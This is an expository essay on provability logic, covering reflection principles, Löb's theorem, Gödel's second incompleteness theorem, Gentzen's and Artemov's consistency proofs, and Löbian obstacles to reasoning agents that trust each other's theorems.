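The system described has exactly the axioms of PA if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it has 0 = 1 as an axiom if the conjecture has a counterexample. The statement that this system is consistent therefore implies the conjecture. Only someone who already knows that the conjecture is true can know that the statement is about PA.

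This trick doesn't work at the finite stages, because their descriptions are fixed. An infinite stage needs a rule that lists the stages below it, and Turing hides the claim in that rule. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that Feferman's proof uses the same device in a much more intricate form. They call Feferman's theorem essentially a negative result, because it shows that the number of steps needed to reach a statement does not measure the statement's strength. If the stages are described naturally, the number of steps does measure strength, but an agent can't then reach an arbitrary truth by choosing a convenient description.

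Some ways of continuing the sequence yield every arithmetical truth along a single path. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that even fairly complicated definitions cannot pick out such a path, and that Feferman himself stressed that these results have limited epistemic significance. An agent can trust each step up only as far as it has grounds for believing that the new axioms describe the system it means to trust.

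### Consistency without containment

A system that certifies PA also proves everything that PA proves. Whenever PA proves φ, the certifying system can check the proof, conclude □_PA φ, and apply the reflection principle to get φ. An agent that doubts some of PA's theorems gains little from a certificate, because the certifying system proves those theorems too.

Being stronger isn't enough either. The system ACA₀ extends PA with sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas define. It proves facts about sets that PA cannot express, but Pakhomov and colleagues point out that it proves exactly the same arithmetical statements as PA. The consistency of PA is an arithmetical statement that PA does not prove, so ACA₀ does not prove it either and cannot certify PA.

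Gentzen found a system that proves PA consistent without containing PA. It starts from primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that allows induction only for properties a direct calculation can settle, and adds one principle about an infinite ordering. The ordering consists of expressions such as ω² · 3 + ω · 5 + 7, compared from the highest term down, like the digits of a number. From ω · 5 you can step down to ω · 4 + 1,000,000, but after at most a million more steps the 4 must drop too, so every descent ends. The exponents may themselves contain ω, as in ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and logicians call the first position above all such expressions ε₀.

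Gentzen assigned one of these expressions to every proof in PA. He then gave a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller expression. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an endless sequence of ever-smaller expressions. The added principle rules out such a sequence, so PA is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA can prove the corresponding principle for every position below ε₀, so Gentzen could not have used a shorter ordering.

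Gentzen's system and PA are not comparable in strength, because his system proves PA's consistency, which PA cannot, but lacks PA's induction for complicated properties. Whether the proof should reassure someone who doubts PA depends on whether they are more confident that the endless descent is impossible than that induction for complicated properties is valid. The proof also does not certify PA, since a system that certified PA would contain it, which Gentzen's does not. Harrison reports that Kreisel and Lévy filled this gap in 1968. They showed that adding the principle about ε₀ to PA, for every property PA's language can express, is equivalent to adding the uniform reflection principle for PA.

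A relative consistency proof avoids the need for any such principle. It shows only that if one system is consistent, so is another, and a weak system can often prove that much. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen independently compared PA with Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms for numbers but a more cautious logic that does not assume "A or not A" for every statement. They replaced every "A or B" with "not (not A and not B)", and every "there is an x with property P" with "not every x lacks property P". Under this translation, "A or not A" becomes

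not (not A and not not A).

Heyting arithmetic (HA) proves the translation of "A or not A", because "not A" and "not not A" contradict each other. The other steps take more work, but every proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) can be turned into an HA proof of the translated statement. The translation leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA would give one in HA. Someone who accepts that HA is consistent therefore has reason to accept that PA is too.

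However, a system can be consistent relative to a sound one without being sound itself. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but it proves a false statement. Knowing that two systems are equiconsistent therefore helps an agent only if consistency is enough to justify the claim it wants to accept.

### Claims that need less than soundness

If a consistent system S can carry out basic arithmetic and proves that every number has a decidable property P, then every number does have P, even if other things S proves are false. Suppose some number k lacked P. A finite calculation would show this, and S could reproduce the calculation, so S would prove that k lacks P. But S also proves that every number has P, so S would be inconsistent.

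David Hilbert wanted to use this argument to justify the abstract parts of mathematics. His example in 1927 was Fermat's last theorem, because it says that no choice of whole numbers satisfies a certain equation, and a calculation can test each choice. If elementary methods proved an abstract theory consistent, a proof of Fermat's last theorem in that theory would yield an elementary proof of the theorem. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that even a very weak arithmetic can prove the equivalence behind this argument, namely that a system is consistent exactly when its reflection principle holds for universal claims about properties that a fast calculation can settle.

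Many safety claims have this form. For example, "this program never executes an illegal instruction" does, because a calculation can test any given number of steps from any given starting state. If the lemma on the display also has this form, an agent that reasons in Gentzen's system can accept it, even though that system does not prove everything PA proves.

If S proves that some number has a decidable property, the agent can search for one by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds one, it has its own evidence and no longer needs to trust S. But the search may never end, even if S is consistent. For example, adding "for some x, 0 + x is not x" to PA without induction gives a consistent system, but a search for that x would run forever. Harrison calls a system 1-consistent if every existence claim of this kind that it proves is true.

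The statement □A is a search claim, because it amounts to "a search through all texts will find a proof of A". An agent that has established □A could run this search and, if the agent is right about the machine, would eventually find a proof that it can check. In practice the search could take far too long, so the agent still has a reason to want line 2 of the argument in PA₁.

The twin prime conjecture states that above every number there are two primes that differ by 2, which means that a search upward from any number would find such a pair. If a system proved the conjecture, its consistency would not be enough to guarantee that every search succeeds, but its 1-consistency would. More complicated claims require stronger forms of the reflection principle.

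### Procedures proved correct once

Builders of proof assistants use the same idea to save time. Some problems have a fast procedure that gives the right answer without producing a proof. For example, a truth table settles whether a formula made with "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. In an LCF-style assistant, the procedure must produce each theorem through the kernel's functions. Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz objected in 1979 that programs of this kind only combine existing rules, so users cannot add a new one. The alternative is to prove the procedure correct once and accept its answers from then on.

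In Harrison's account, the user first proves that whenever a procedure D accepts a formula φ, φ has a proof. To prove a particular φ, the assistant runs D on it and, if D accepts, concludes that φ has a proof, written □φ. Adding the reflection principle as axioms would allow the step from □φ to φ, but would also make the system stronger. Harrison instead considers a rule that lets one infer φ after proving □φ. If the system is 1-consistent, any provable □φ is true, so φ already has an ordinary proof. The rule then adds no new theorems and only saves the work of writing that proof out.

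This rule covers only proofs in the original system. Proofs that use the rule need a new version of □ and a further rule, and so on for each rule added. An agent reading the machine's display could use the rule, but only if the machine had not used it.

Robert Boyer and J Moore took a more direct approach in 1981. Their prover lets users define a function, MEANING, that takes an expression as data and calculates its value for given values of the variables. Suppose a procedure simplifies x + y = x + z to y = z. The user proves by induction that the simplified expression always has the same meaning as the original, and the prover can then use the procedure on any expression it covers. This is the soundness argument on a small scale, and Tarski's theorem does not block it because MEANING covers only part of the language.

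Harrison doubted in 1995 that proof assistants needed to prove procedures correct so that they could run outside the kernel. Such a proof is usually harder than programming the procedure to work through the kernel, which already rules out false theorems. He measured the slowdown from using the kernel on binary decision diagrams, a fast method for testing logical formulas that he chose because it suits the kernel badly. The kernel version ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation. He argued that most users of the proof assistant HOL spent their time thinking of proofs rather than waiting for the computer, and that nobody had shown that the kernel slowed any procedure by more than a constant factor.

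A constant-factor slowdown matters more when the proofs are enormous. Harrison's factor of 40 would have turned the 2,608 days of verified checking for the Pythagorean triples problem into about 286 years. This is only a rough estimate, because Harrison measured the factor on quite different software.

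## Why can a system not certify its own proofs?

The agent in front of the display reasons in PA, and so does the machine. The agent could accept the lemma A without seeing its proof, and without moving up to PA₁, if PA itself proved the entry "if □A, then A". (Without a subscript, □ refers to PA.) In 1955 Martin Löb found exactly which entries of this kind PA proves:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

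PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" exactly when it proves φ. One direction is Löb's theorem. The other is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any ψ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this holds even though everything PA proves is in fact true, and so all these conditionals are true. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" only if it proves the conjecture.

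### What PA can prove about its own proofs

Löb's proof uses three facts about PA called the derivability conditions. These conditions replaced a more complicated set that Hilbert and Paul Bernays used in 1939.

- Checking: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof of φ has a code number, and a finite calculation confirms that the number codes a proof of φ. PA can reproduce that calculation.
- Combining: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one writes them one after the other and adds ψ by modus ponens.
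- Internal checking: PA proves □φ → □□φ. The argument for Checking is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves that whenever φ has a proof, □φ has one too.

Checking is a rule about statements that PA has already proved. It does not give the implication φ → □φ, which would mean that PA proves φ whenever φ is true. That implication is false for any true statement that PA does not prove.

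The proof also needs a statement ψ that refers to its own provability:

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Gödel's code numbers make this possible. Some formulas have a variable x that stands for a number, and one can put the formula's own code number in place of x. Call the result the formula's self-application. Now let B(x) be the formula

"if PA proves the self-application of the formula with code x, then φ",

and let b be its code. Take ψ to be B(b), which is the self-application of B. Written out, ψ is "if PA proves the self-application of the formula with code b, then φ". The formula with code b is B, and its self-application is ψ. So ψ amounts to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". PA proves this equivalence, because working out the code of a self-application is a simple calculation.

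### The derivation

Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves every line of this table.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Construction of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Checking, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Combining, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | Combining |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal checking |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
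| 8 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Line 9 and the construction of ψ |
| 11 | □ψ | Checking, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold whether or not PA proves □φ → φ. They show that anyone with a proof of ψ could turn it into a proof of φ, because ψ gives □ψ → φ and checking the proof of ψ gives □ψ. Only line 8 relies on trust in PA. It turns line 7 into line 9, which is what ψ states. PA has therefore proved ψ, and φ follows from that proof.

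The argument resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. PA avoids this absurdity because ψ refers to provability instead of truth, and PA cannot in general infer a sentence from the claim that it is provable. Line 8 supplies that inference for φ, and the puzzle's reasoning then proves φ.

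The derivation also shows how to turn any proof of □A → A into a proof of A, by inserting it at line 8. An agent that has proved □A → A would therefore never need to be shown a proof of A, because it could construct one itself.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a statement H that amounts to "PA proves H". Since H is equivalent to □H, PA proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. PA can also carry out the proof of Löb's theorem about itself, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

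### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be 0 = 1. Then □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to Con(PA), the usual arithmetical statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931. In this case ψ amounts to "PA does not prove ψ", the kind of sentence Gödel used.

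Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves "not □φ", the statement that PA does not prove φ. Adding "not φ" to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves φ, and PA proves this equivalence. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

Both theorems also hold for stronger systems, including set theory, so an agent cannot escape them by adopting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the standard proofs of the second theorem need a system with roughly the strength of primitive recursive arithmetic, the system Gentzen started from. A version exists for Robinson arithmetic, which is essentially PA without induction, but logicians dispute whether such a weak system can express its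 own consistency. The entry also notes that the theorem concerns only what a system can derive from its own axioms, so people may still have a conclusive argument that the system is consistent.

### Adding the missing trust

If PA does not prove the entries, an agent might add them as axioms. The result depends on which system the new axioms refer to.

Suppose they refer to the enlarged system itself. The construction of ψ also allows a system to refer to itself, so one can define a system PA* whose axioms are those of PA and, for each φ,

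if PA* proves φ, then φ.

The derivability conditions hold for PA*, and line 8 is now an axiom for every φ, so the derivation proves every statement, including 0 = 1. An agent that adopted PA* could prove that any action was safe. Even the single axiom "PA* does not prove 0 = 1" would make the system inconsistent.

PA₁ avoids this because its new axioms refer only to PA. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA₁, so PA₁ proves "if PA₁ proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The same is true of PA₂ and every later stage.

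An agent could instead add the rule Harrison considers, which lets it infer φ once it has proved □φ. If PA is sound, the rule adds no theorems, because any φ it yields already has an ordinary proof.

The rule that infers φ from □φ adds no theorems, so the agent still cannot prove the instances of □φ → φ that it could not prove before. To prove one, it would have to suppose □φ and derive φ, but the rule applies only once the agent has proved □φ without assumptions.

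The rule that infers φ from □φ can make an unsound system inconsistent. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves □(0 = 1), so the rule would let it infer 0 = 1. An agent that adopts the rule for PA therefore assumes that every statement □φ that PA proves is true, which PA itself does not prove.

### What the agent can still do

An agent can use its own proofs despite Löb's theorem. Once it has proved φ in PA, it can build on φ without first proving that PA is sound.

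The agent can also check any proof it is given. For each particular number p and statement φ, PA proves

if p codes a proof of φ, then φ.

If p codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If it doesn't, a calculation shows this, and the implication holds because its first part is false. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing that PA proves all these explicit versions of the reflection principle. They cover the case in which the machine prints its proof. But the display establishes only that some p codes a proof of A, not which one. PA proves the implication for each p separately but has no single proof for all of them, just as PA without induction proves each equation 0 + n = n but not the general law.

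PA can certify its own finite fragments, and it can also rule out contradictions up to any given length. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) cites Pavel Pudlák's 1986 result that, for each m, PA proves the statement "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 of length m or less". The length of this proof grows no faster than a fixed power of m, whereas checking every text of that length would take exponentially many steps. An agent that will only meet proofs up to a known length can therefore establish in PA that none of them ends in 0 = 1, but this does not show that their conclusions are true.

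### Why a self-proof would be poor evidence

A proof of Con(PA) in PA would not reassure anyone who doubted PA, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. PA* proves its own consistency in this way. By Gödel's theorem, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would show that PA is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem also rules out a much more useful kind of proof, the consistency proof by elementary methods that Hilbert wanted. If PA does not prove Con(PA), neither does any part of PA. Someone who accepts only some of PA's axioms therefore cannot use those to prove that the full set is consistent. Gentzen's proof is not blocked by this because it uses a principle about the infinite ordering that PA cannot prove.

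### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Dan Willard constructed consistent systems that prove their own consistency. Their language has subtraction and division as basic operations and expresses multiplication only as a relation among three numbers. Such a system can confirm a particular product, for example by dividing Cole's number by one of his factors to get the other. But it cannot prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product.

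This matters because the codes of statements and proofs are very large numbers. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, whereas squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. A system that cannot prove that products exist cannot, in general, prove that the numbers needed to code operations on proofs exist, so some steps behind Löb's derivation are unavailable. Willard can therefore add an axiom that amounts to "this system, including this axiom, is consistent" without producing a contradiction, even though the same kind of axiom made PA* inconsistent.

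Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) calls these systems self-justifying and describes how narrow the exception is. Work by Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Edward Nelson, and Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris shows that even a natural system that proves only that every number has a successor cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs with modus ponens. Willard's systems with total addition instead prove their consistency for semantic tableaux, a restricted kind of proof that cannot use lemmas. Gentzen's method removes lemmas from ordinary proofs, but the resulting proofs can be enormously longer, and these weak systems cannot prove that they exist.

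The systems also give an agent little reason to trust them. The proof of consistency is one line that only quotes the axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is a separate argument in ordinary arithmetic, so an agent has to trust ordinary arithmetic first. Such systems are also much too weak to certify PA, so they don't help the agent with the display.

The agent would not want to give up multiplication completely. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, is complete, and a program can decide every statement in its language. But that language cannot express claims about proofs, so no statement in it could certify the theory's own proofs.

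### Other definitions of provability

A different approach keeps all of PA but changes the formula that stands for "PA proves φ". Grobner gives a deliberately crude example, in which a statement counts as provable if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1. PA then immediately proves that 0 = 1 is not provable. But the new formula no longer satisfies Combining, because there might be proofs of some φ and of φ → 0 = 1, and 0 = 1 would still not count as provable.

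J. Barkley Rosser used a subtler definition in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. A Rosser proof of φ is an ordinary proof of φ for which no text with a smaller code proves "not φ". PA can show that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof:

1. Take some proof that 0 is not 1, and let k be its code.
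2. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k is not a Rosser proof, because the proof with code k comes first.
3. Only finitely many codes are left, and a calculation confirms that none of them belongs to a proof of 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, Rosser proofs are exactly the ordinary proofs, because no statement has both a proof and a proof of its negation. But the self-proof is useless as evidence. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), the philosopher Riki Heck points out that even Robinson arithmetic proves many inconsistent systems consistent in Rosser's sense, which requires only that a proof of "0 is not 1" come before the first proof of 0 = 1. The obvious argument for Combining also fails. Joining a Rosser proof of φ → ψ to a Rosser proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, but PA cannot rule out an earlier proof of "not ψ".

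In 1960 Feferman changed the definition of an axiom of PA. His definition goes through PA's axioms in a fixed order and counts an axiom only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones taken together. PA proves that the counted axioms never lead to 0 = 1, because any proof uses finitely many of them, and the last of these in the order counts only if everything up to it is consistent. If PA is consistent, all its axioms count, and the theorems are the same as before. If PA were inconsistent, the definition would exclude the first axiom that made the list inconsistent and every later one, and the remaining axioms would still be consistent. The statement PA proves is therefore true either way, so it gives no information about whether PA is consistent.

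Feferman's definition satisfies Checking and Combining, so by Löb's derivation it must fail Internal checking. It also rules out mechanical checking, because confirming that an axiom counts would require a program to establish that a set of axioms is consistent, which no finite search through texts can do.

Michael Detlefsen and others have debated whether the derivability conditions are essential to the idea of provability or only one convenient way to formalize it. An agent that relies on proofs has a practical reason to want these conditions, because it needs to combine lemmas from different sources and recheck the result. It cannot do the first if its definition of provability lacks Combining, or the second if the definition lacks a mechanical check.

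### Consistency, one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps the usual definition of proof but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong statement of consistency. He first made this argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). In the latest version, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts Gödel's theorem itself but claims to refute the common view that no system can prove its own consistency.

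Artemov's reason is that PA's axioms also hold in structures other than the natural numbers. These structures contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by elements larger than all of these, called non-standard numbers. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some such structure has an element c that satisfies the formula for "c codes a proof of 0 = 1". But c is non-standard, so it does not code any text that a person or machine could write. In his view, consistency concerns only actual proofs, and the "for every x" in Con(PA) is too strong a requirement.

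He replaces Con(PA) with a list of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these by calculation. If it is inconsistent, it proves them anyway, because it proves everything. The fact that PA proves every statement on the list therefore shows nothing, so Artemov asks for more. A selector proof consists of

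- a procedure that takes any number n and returns a PA proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and
- a single proof, also in PA, that the procedure always succeeds.

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) gives a procedure that takes any PA proof D, picks one of PA's limited truth formulas that covers D, and constructs a PA proof that every line of D is true according to that formula. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to the formula, 0 = 1 is not a line of D. PA can verify that the procedure finds a suitable formula for every D.

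Artemov also discusses a puzzle that M. Vardi put to him in 2021. The puzzle builds a series of systems in stages, starting with PA, where each new stage adds an axiom stating that the previous stage is consistent. U is the system with all these axioms. Any proof in U uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to one of the stages. An axiom of U states that this stage is consistent, so the proof does not end in 0 = 1. The argument seems to prove that U is consistent using only what U contains, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The standard answer is that U has a different axiom for each stage and no single proof that covers them all. Artemov agrees that U does not prove Con(U), but he accepts the argument as a proof of consistency, whose procedure is to find the stage a given proof belongs to and quote the axiom stating that this stage is consistent.

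The first version of Artemov's argument drew objections on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, replied that logicians had long known similar results about finite parts of set theory and large fragments of PA. In a second message, Chow granted that one can defend treating a pattern of infinitely many proofs as a proof of consistency. He thought the idea was old and had not caught on because people hesitate to count such a pattern as a finite proof. Artemov's later papers have an answer to that hesitation, because the selector and its verification form a finite object.

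Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that if patterns of proof are to count, they belong to a stronger system, whose consistency Hilbert would then have needed to prove. Artemov replies that selector proofs add no theorems to PA, because PA already proves each statement on the list.

In the notes that discuss Rosser's definition, Heck raised a more damaging objection about the formula

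"for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1".

A fragment of PA proves this for every system T that contains Robinson arithmetic, including PA with 0 = 1 as an added axiom. As with Artemov's list, a consistent T proves each case by calculation, and an inconsistent T proves everything. Artemov replied that he had been misunderstood, since his paper had compared this notion unfavourably with his real proposal. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was an informal version of the same thing and could easily be formalized as a proof of this formula.

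Artemov himself gives an example of a sham selector. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it returns the calculation. If so, it extends that proof of 0 = 1 into a proof that n does not code one, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this procedure always succeeds. Artemov rejects it because it gives no reason to think that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, whereas his own procedure argues from the truth of the lines in D. But both procedures satisfy the formal definition of a selector proof, so only the informal reasoning distinguishes them. Artemov accepts this and replies that the traditional view needs the same kind of judgement, because someone must decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not. This reply defends his choice of definition but does not strengthen the formal result.

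Gadsby shows how little the formal result requires. PA has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when PA proves

if PA is consistent, then W is consistent.

When W is PA, this is true by logic alone. Gadsby notes that the general result allows sham selectors, and he takes no position on whether Artemov's list is the right way to express consistency. The result also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019.

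Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. The result shows that a system can verify derivations it already has, but Löb's theorem never prevented that. He also writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the system.

The agent in front of the display knows only that A is provable (□A), so it has no derivation to give to the selector. Grobner, who extends Artemov's method to set theory, states that selector proofs yield neither the reflection principle nor Con(PA). For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Even to conclude from this that no number codes such a proof, the agent would have to assume that whatever PA proves is true, which is what it was trying to prove.

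## Can reasoners pass a theorem along without checking its proof?

When the agent and the machine both reason in PA, the agent can get only part of the way from the lemma A on the display to the action. With Safe for "action X is safe", it can prove:

1. □A, because the machine displays only statements it has proved in PA.
2. A → Safe, which the agent has proved.
3. □(A → Safe), by Checking, from line 2.
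4. □Safe, by Combining, from lines 1 and 3.

The agent now knows that PA proves the action safe, but it may act only once it has proved Safe itself. It could finish the proof with either □A → A or □Safe → Safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A, and □Safe → Safe only if it proves Safe. Internal checking only adds boxes, taking the agent from □Safe to □□Safe, □□□Safe and so on.

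### An endless line of advisors

One remedy would be to let reasoners that use the same system accept each other's theorems outright. Benja Fallenstein wrote *Naturalistic trust among AIs* during a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. The essay illustrates the danger of this remedy with a parable.

A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and her listener asks for the proof. She says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has carefully established that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states a theorem only after checking its proof. The listener asks for the advisor's proof, but the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor. In the parable, human history has no beginning, so the line of advisors has no first member, and everyone in it accepted the theorem because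 the previous person did. When the listener objects that nobody has ever proved it, the mathematician replies that infinitely many people have, each in a slightly different way, since each proof cites a different advisor.

If their system includes the principle "if this system proves φ, then φ", no one in the line has broken a rule. But a line in which nobody accepts the theorem would break no rule either, because nobody would have a predecessor to cite. The mathematicians' reasoning doesn't depend on what the theorem states, so they could also pass along 0 = 1. PA*, which adds the principle to PA, is inconsistent.

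With a sound system, the advisors cannot all trust each other like this. A mathematician who reasons in PA₁ can accept a theorem because her advisor proved it in PA. The advisor can accept a theorem that someone else proved from a fixed finite set of PA's axioms. Each person needs a stronger system than her own advisor uses. Fallenstein expected such a chain of advisors to end after finitely many steps with someone who had proved the theorem directly, but had no formal proof of this.

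According to the essay, any satisfactory solution needs some quantity that decreases from each person to the one before and runs out at the person who did the work. That quantity could be the strength of each reasoner's system, but then reasoners of equal strength could never trust each other. This would rule out trust between the agent and the machine, since both use PA.

### Counting the steps

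Weaver suggested a simple rule that lets the agent act if it has proved Safe, or □Safe, or □□Safe, and so on for any finite number of □s. Under this rule, line 4 above is enough for the agent to act.

If PA is sound, the rule permits only actions that PA can prove safe, for the same reason that inferring φ from a proved □φ adds no theorems. The agent can also act on a theorem whose proof is too long to write out, such as the statement G, which has no PA proof shorter than a googolplex symbols.

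Other machines can use the rule to pass lemmas along if they attach a number to each lemma. Here □ⁿA means A with n copies of □ in front, so □⁰A is A itself. A machine displays A with the number n when it has proved □ⁿA, so a machine that has proved A directly shows 0. A second machine that reads this display can conclude only □A, that PA proves A, so it shows 1.

Suppose a machine learns A from a display reading 1584. It can establish that PA proves □¹⁵⁸⁴A, written □¹⁵⁸⁵A, so its own display must show at least 1585. To show 1584, it would have to infer □¹⁵⁸⁴A from □¹⁵⁸⁵A. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that implication only if it already proves □¹⁵⁸⁴A.

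Anyone who traces the lemma back from the display reading 1585 finds a smaller number at each link. After at most 1,585 links, they reach a machine that did not take the lemma from a display. In the essay's version, this is the advisor who proved the theorem, but it could also be a machine that proved only that a proof exists. For G, a machine could show the number 1 although nobody had written out the enormous proof. This rule prevents an endless line of advisors, because a whole number cannot keep decreasing without going below zero.

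### When the number is missing

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky shared a doubt about Weaver's rule. Suppose a machine displays A whenever it has proved □ⁿA for some n, but does not display n. The machine accepts statements on the same grounds as the agent, yet the agent cannot use its lemmas.

From the display, the agent can prove the statement E:

for some n, PA proves □ⁿA.

To act, it needs a particular number k for which it can prove □ᵏSafe. It could get this from □ᵏA, but the step from E to □ᵏA is not generally available:

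1. Suppose PA proves E → □ᵏA for some particular k.
2. PA also proves □(□ᵏA) → E, because k is then an example of the number that E requires.
3. So PA proves □(□ᵏA) → □ᵏA.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □ᵏA.

If PA is sound, it follows that PA proves A. So the agent could make this step only for lemmas that PA already proves, as with □A → A. The parable gives a reason not to add the step as a new rule. If every machine could treat E as grounds for displaying A, each could rely on the one before it, and no number would decrease along the line.

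It might seem simpler to ignore the □s and treat every provable statement as if they were absent. Weaver shows that this fails. PA proves the statement

□Con(PA) → □(0 = 1),

which expresses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Without the □s, it becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

The rule has another gap even when no number is missing. Suppose an agent has proved "A or □A". Weaver points out that either half alone would let it act, but it may be unable to prove A, □A or any □ᵏA. For example, PA proves "Con(PA) or □Con(PA)", because if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything. But if PA is sound, it does not prove Con(PA), and so it does not prove □ᵏCon(PA) for any k. A rule that accepted the disjunction would therefore let the agent act on a claim that PA does not prove. Weaver's fuller proposal covers such cases by adding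 a notion of assertibility.

### Can ever weaker systems form an endless line?

Fallenstein's guess about the advisors concerns systems that get weaker at each step. Gödel's theorem already rules out a circle. Suppose T and U both contain PA, and each proves the other consistent. T can prove that if T were inconsistent, U could confirm this by a calculation. Since U also proves that T is consistent, U would then be inconsistent. But T proves that U is consistent, so T proves its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that the same reasoning excludes longer circles.

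An endless line is different. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found the answer, which has two parts:

- Such a sequence exists, and its systems can all be sound extensions of PA.
- No such sequence exists for which PA itself proves that every system in it proves the next one consistent.

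Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give a short proof of the second part. They work with a weaker basic system than PA, but the argument is the same for PA. Let D be the statement that some program lists an endless sequence of systems, each consisting of PA and possibly further axioms, such that

- the first system is consistent,
- each system proves the next one consistent, and
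- PA proves that each system proves the next one consistent.

Now add D to PA as an axiom and reason in the enlarged system:

1. Take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of the kind D describes, and drop T₀ from it.
2. PA proves that each remaining system proves the next one consistent. T₀ contains PA, so T₀ proves this as well. It also proves that PA proves it, by Checking.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent.
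4. By lines 2 and 3, T₀ proves that the shortened sequence has all three properties, so T₀ proves D.
5. T₀ is consistent, contains PA and proves D. Therefore PA with D added is consistent.

The enlarged system has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that D is false, and since PA is sound, D is false.

Line 2 depends on PA proving the descent. Without that proof, each remaining system would still prove the next one consistent, but T₀ might not prove this and might even prove the opposite. The sequence also has to come from a program so that T₀ can identify its members by calculation.

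### A line that never ends

In a note from the same workshop, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an example that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano. It uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The system Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

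Assume that ZFC is consistent. For each particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. To show this for all n at once by the same argument, PA would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it cannot do. PA cannot prove the general statement in any other way either, so the example doesn't conflict with the theorem.

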